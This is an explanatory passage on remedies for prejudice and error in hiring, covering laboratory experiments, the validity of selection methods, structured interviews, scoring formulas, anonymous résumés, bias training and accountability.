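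Axt and Lai ran eight experiments with 7,921 volunteers to test which remedies reduce prejudice and which reduce error. In seven of them, people read 64 applications to an imaginary honour society and accepted about half. Each application gave two grade averages, the quality of a recommendation letter and an interview score. Half of the applicants were better qualified than the other half, so the researchers could count errors. Most versions also included a photograph, and participants favoured good-looking applicants. The researchers used signal detection theory to measure this favouritism as the difference between the criteria participants used for the two groups.

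| Change to the task | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Criterion gap without it | Criterion gap with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the photographs | 67.5% | 69.7% | 0.12 | None possible |
| Hide the applicants' political party | 69.3% | 70.7% | 0.14 | None possible |
| Allow only 1.8 seconds per decision | 67.3% | 61.2% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Allow only 1.5 seconds | 66.1% | 59.6% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
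| Require a wait of 4.5 seconds | 67.3% | 70.0% | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Tell people to think hard | 67.5% | 69.1% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Tell people to trust their instincts | 67.5% | 66.5% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Warn people about favouring good looks | 67.2% | 68.0% | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Warn them and require the wait | 67.2% | 68.9% | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Time and effort changed accuracy, but the small accompanying changes in the gap could be due to chance. The warning removed the gap, but its effect on accuracy could also be due to chance. Only hiding the information, or combining the warning with the wait, improved both. In the remaining experiment, participants had a fraction of a second to decide whether to shoot men on a screen who held either guns or harmless objects. With less time they made more errors (23.4 on average instead of 15.5), but the gap between their criteria for Black and white targets didn't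 reliably change.

Reducing noise did little for the less attractive applicants in these experiments. Waiting raised people's sensitivity from 1.00 to 1.18. If the criterion gap stays at 0.13, that narrows the difference in acceptance rates between equally qualified groups only from about 4.6 to 4.4 percentage points. An improvement as large as the one in the internship example would narrow it much more, but no group of participants got far above 70 per cent accuracy.

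Axt and Lai think improving accuracy may matter more where errors do serious harm and the right answer is clear, as in police shootings. They think reducing bias may be more practical where people disagree about what counts as good performance, as in teaching. They asked 1,519 Americans to choose between a training programme that would reduce errors and one that would spread them more evenly. About 61 per cent preferred fewer errors when the problem was police shootings, but only 48 per cent did when it was the admission of women to a mathematics department.

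### Several assessors

Averaging the scores of several assessors is the simplest remedy for noise. Mean squared error is the sum of squared bias and variance, and averaging *n* independent scores divides the variance by *n* but leaves the shared bias unchanged. If each assessor's random errors have a standard deviation of ten points, and every assessor also takes five points off candidates from group B, averaging 25 scores reduces the standard deviation to two points but leaves the five-point penalty in place.

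| Assessors per candidate | Mean squared error, A | Mean squared error, B | Chance that a B candidate loses to an equally good A candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 125 | 64% |
| 4 | 25 | 50 | 76% |
| 16 | 6 | 31 | 92% |

Extra assessors make the scores more accurate for both groups but the contest between the groups less fair. With one assessor, luck often outweighs the five-point penalty, but with 16, luck has almost no effect and the penalty decides nearly every close contest. The same danger appears with Cowgill's consistent recruiter, whose records trained a program never to try the stronger candidates.

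A panel helps against a prejudice that only some of its members hold. If one assessor in four takes five points off group B's scores, the panel's average penalty is 1.25 points. The members have to score separately before they talk, because an assessor who has heard a colleague's opinion may repeat the colleague's error.

Agreement among assessors is a poor guide to whether the remedy has worked. Axt and Lai mention an analysis of research grants in which the median reliability of a single reviewer's rating was 0.33. Averaging the ratings of four independent reviewers would raise that to about 0.66. But reviewers who share a prejudice will also agree, so high reliability could mean that they are accurate or wrong in the same way.

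### Structured interviews

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions, and the interviewer scores the answers against a guide written beforehand. *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) combined results covering 86,311 people and found that an interview's validity depends partly on whether it is structured.

For years, the standard figures for comparing hiring methods came from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains why many of those figures were too high. Range restriction, the narrowing of scores among people a firm has already selected, lowers a test's correlation with performance, so researchers correct the correlation upwards. They usually took the size of this correction from studies of applicants.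 But about 80 per cent of studies were of existing staff, whom the firm had chosen by other means, and in those studies the narrowing is usually slight.

The table gives the old and new estimates of validity for some common methods. The "low end" is the validity that about nine in ten settings should exceed. The last column shows how many standard deviations white candidates' average score is above Black candidates'.

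| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low end | Black–white gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored by what has predicted performance | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
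| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.32 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.49 |

If a firm hires the top scorer of ten applicants, that person will on average perform about 0.65 standard deviations better than the typical applicant if the scores came from structured interviews, and about 0.29 better if they came from unstructured ones. But structured interviews vary a great deal. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues put the usual range of correlations between their scores and job performance at 0.18 to 0.66, so a poor structured interview may predict no better than an unstructured one. They suggest that a cautious employer might choose the biographical questionnaire, which predicts slightly less well on average but has a higher bottom to its range.

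Structured interviews mainly reduce noise, because candidates' ratings no longer depend on which questions occur to the interviewer. They also give a prejudiced interviewer less freedom. The gap between Black and white candidates' ratings is smaller in structured interviews, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, since structured and unstructured interviews may measure different things. Structure doesn't help if the questions favour group A, because the interviewer will then consistently misjudge group B.

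### Combining scores by formula

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, compared expert judgement with formulas for combining applicants' interview and test results. The formulas treated every applicant alike and never used information that the experts lacked. The analysis covered 25 samples from 17 studies. For job performance, the formulas improved prediction by more than 50 per cent, even over experts who knew the job and the organisation.

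Experts do worse than formulas mainly because they weigh the same facts differently for different people. Suppose one candidate scores 70 in the interview and 50 on a work sample, and another scores 50 and 70. A formula with equal weights gives both 60. A recruiter who gives the interview 70 per cent of the weight scores them 64 and 56. If she gives the work sample 70 per cent the next day, the order reverses.

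The same freedom can hide prejudice. A recruiter who favours men could give more weight to a man's better result and to a woman's worse one. Both men with these scores would then get 64 and both women 56, and the recruiter could give a respectable reason for each decision. Fixing the weights in advance prevents this as well as erratic inconsistency, so it is one of the few remedies that reduce both prejudice and error.

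Whether a formula reduces prejudice as well as error depends on where its weights come from. Kuncel and colleagues report from earlier research that a formula using an expert's own average weights usually predicts better than the expert does. The formula removes the expert's inconsistency but keeps any regular habit, such as marking down graduates of women's colleges. An employer who builds a formula this way may therefore make fewer errors but apply any prejudice more consistently.

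A formula can also give weight to methods with smaller score gaps between groups. Sackett and colleagues calculated that removing the cognitive test from a combination of six methods lowers validity only from 0.61 to 0.56, whereas older estimates implied a fall from 0.66 to 0.46. An employer who dropped the test to increase diversity would therefore lose much less accuracy than the older estimates suggested. The test remains useful for jobs with long and expensive training, and where applicants have no experience to assess.

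Kuncel and colleagues review research suggesting that people are good at collecting information but worse at combining it. They don't suggest replacing interviewers altogether. An interviewer can still score the answers, and a formula can combine the scores.

### Hiding names

Hiding information that reveals a candidate's group is meant to prevent prejudice, and in Axt and Lai's experiments it also made people slightly more accurate. Outside the laboratory, it can harm minority candidates. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, studied a French programme in which the public employment service removed identifying details from the résumés it sent to firms. Firms that volunteered were randomly assigned to receive either anonymous or ordinary résumés. Those that received anonymous résumés were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

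One explanation is that firms already keen to hire from minorities were more willing to volunteer, and hiding names stopped them from acting on that preference. The other is that employers treat bad signs more leniently when they know that an applicant belongs to a minority. For example, a long gap between jobs is weaker evidence of low ability if other employers have been rejecting the applicant because of her name. An employer who can't see the name may underestimate her, in which case hiding names would remove prejudice from the decision but introduce an error. The firms' interview and hiring rates can't show whether this leniency made their judgements more accurate or simply favoured minority candidates.

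The two results are compatible. Axt and Lai made looks and party unrelated to merit, and their participants favoured one group. Hiding names should help in a firm like that, but a firm that doesn't know which way its recruiters lean can't assume it will. It can find out by giving some recruiters anonymous résumés and others ordinary ones, as the French programme did with firms.

Even where anonymising applications works, the anonymity ends at the interview. One recruiter in Lashkari and Cheng's study suggested hiding names and gender at first, then revealing them at the end to check the diversity of the shortlist. Another thought that bias "goes much deeper than just having somebody block out a name".

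### Warnings and training

Axt and Lai's warning removed a measurable bias in a few sentences, which is encouraging for people who run bias training. But about nine in ten participants said they didn't want looks to affect their decisions, so the warning told them about a habit they would have rejected anyway. A recruiter who thinks his dislike of group B is justified has no similar wish to keep it out of his decisions, so a warning wouldn't help him in the same way.

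The warning also didn't make people better at spotting merit. In an earlier study by Axt and Nosek, people who received a similar warning became stricter with attractive applicants and more lenient with the others, whatever their qualifications. That evens out the treatment of the groups but means rejecting some good applicants for being good-looking. Adding the 4.5-second wait avoided this problem.

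Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, since participants began the task straight after the warning. Axt and Lai expect lasting change to need something stronger, and think people may react differently to warnings about race or gender, by denying that they are biased or by trying especially hard not to be. They cite a programme to break habits of gender bias, after which university science departments hired more women. The hiring results don't show whether the departments became less partial, more accurate or both.

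Some researchers are sceptical of training as a remedy. Lashkari and Cheng cite Collins, who argues that education changes conscious beliefs but not unconscious bias. Collins prefers firm requirements like the Rooney rule, under which American football teams must interview at least one minority candidate for head coach. Lashkari and Cheng also cite Williamson and colleagues, who worry that employers treat unconscious-bias training as a "silver bullet" and neglect measures with more lasting effects. The Rooney rule ensures that a minority candidate is interviewed, but it doesn't make the interviewer more accurate or impartial.

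### Accountability for process or for diversity

People may judge more carefully if they have to explain themselves, but it matters what they have to explain. Self, Mitchell and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency*, asked 297 business students to sort 75 applicants for a junior management job into seven categories, from "definitely interview" to "definitely not interview". One group answered anonymously. A second expected to explain their method to an experimenter who would check that they had judged everyone consistently and fairly. A third expected to justify their choices to an experimenter who would compare the share of women and minorities among their picks with the share in the pool, which was 60 per cent.

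The students who had to explain their method treated equally qualified white men, white women, Black men and Black women about equally. Those who had to justify their numbers preferred the women and Black candidates to equally qualified white men in five of six comparisons. They also put somewhat weaker candidates in the second-best category, although the two groups chose equally good candidates for most of the others. The students who had to justify their numbers rated how much they felt the company trusted them at an average of 4.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.06 for the anonymous students and 4.99 for those who had to explain their method.

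The study is good evidence that a numerical target can create partiality where there was none. An American employer who acted on that partiality could face a claim of disparate treatment, as New Haven did after it threw out its firefighters' exam. But the students showed no prejudice against women or Black candidates that accountability could have corrected. In a firm whose recruiters take five points off group B, pressure to favour that group might make the scores more accurate.

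Holding people accountable for their process can also reduce error. Self and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Brtek and Motowidlo in which people rated answers from 30 recorded interviews. Ratings from people who expected to justify their procedure matched supervisors' later assessments better than other people's ratings did. People who expected their ratings to be compared with experts' ratings did worse, although that instruction was meant to make them care about getting the right answer.

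### What recruiters and job seekers proposed

Most of the practices that Lashkari and Cheng's interviewees suggested address one fault more than the other.

| Practice | Who suggested it | Effect on prejudice | Effect on error | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set clear criteria and keep checking them | Recruiters | Limits shifting standards | Reduces noise | A bad criterion excludes the same people every time |
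| Interview as a team | Both | Dilutes a prejudice that few members hold | Reduces noise if members score separately | A shared prejudice decides more cases |
| Look beyond the CV | Both | None | Adds evidence | Online profiles reveal age, race and looks |
| Adapt the interview to the person | Recruiters | May give it more room | Unclear | Answers become hard to compare |
| Put candidates at ease | Both | None | Helps nervous candidates show their ability | Small talk favours people like the interviewer |
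| Ask about the work itself | Job seekers | Leaves less room for personal liking | Adds relevant evidence | Excludes people who could learn on the job |
| Talk openly about bias | Recruiters | Helps people who want to be fair | Little | Overcorrection |
| Give honest feedback and explain the process | Job seekers | Little | Little | None obvious |

The suggestion to ask job candidates about the work itself has the best support. One job seeker wanted companies to turn a problem they were trying to solve into a question, and Sackett and colleagues found that methods built around a particular job generally predict performance best.

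Adapting the interview to the person conflicts most directly with the evidence. One recruiter changed her approach to suit each candidate because some take over the conversation while reserved ones need a question for every answer. Another said that a candidate who scored 77 per cent might communicate better than one who scored 80, and that the scores alone were not enough to judge them. But a recruiter who overrides the scores is weighing the same facts differently for different people, which is how the experts studied by Kuncel and colleagues lost accuracy. A job seeker in the same study as the recruiters complained that good talkers can win over recruiters at the expense of introverts with better technical skills. If communication matters in the job, the firm can score it for everyone and decide its weight beforehand.

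Changing the conditions of an interview or test so that a candidate can show her ability makes the score more accurate, provided that the firm still judges everybody's answers by the same standard. A deaf candidate may need written questions, and a nervous one may need a few minutes of conversation before she can think clearly. One job seeker failed a live coding test with the interviewer sitting next to him, but did much better on take-home tests.

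Feedback hardly changes who gets the job, but the job seekers still thought companies owed it to people who had spent hours preparing. *Fair selection* (Lucy, Mason and colleagues, 2023), a review for the British association of personnel managers, reports an analysis of 26 experiments in which explaining a selection process made candidates see it as slightly fairer. An explanation can make a bad process easier to accept as well as a good one, so an employer can't use candidates' satisfaction to check for prejudice or error.
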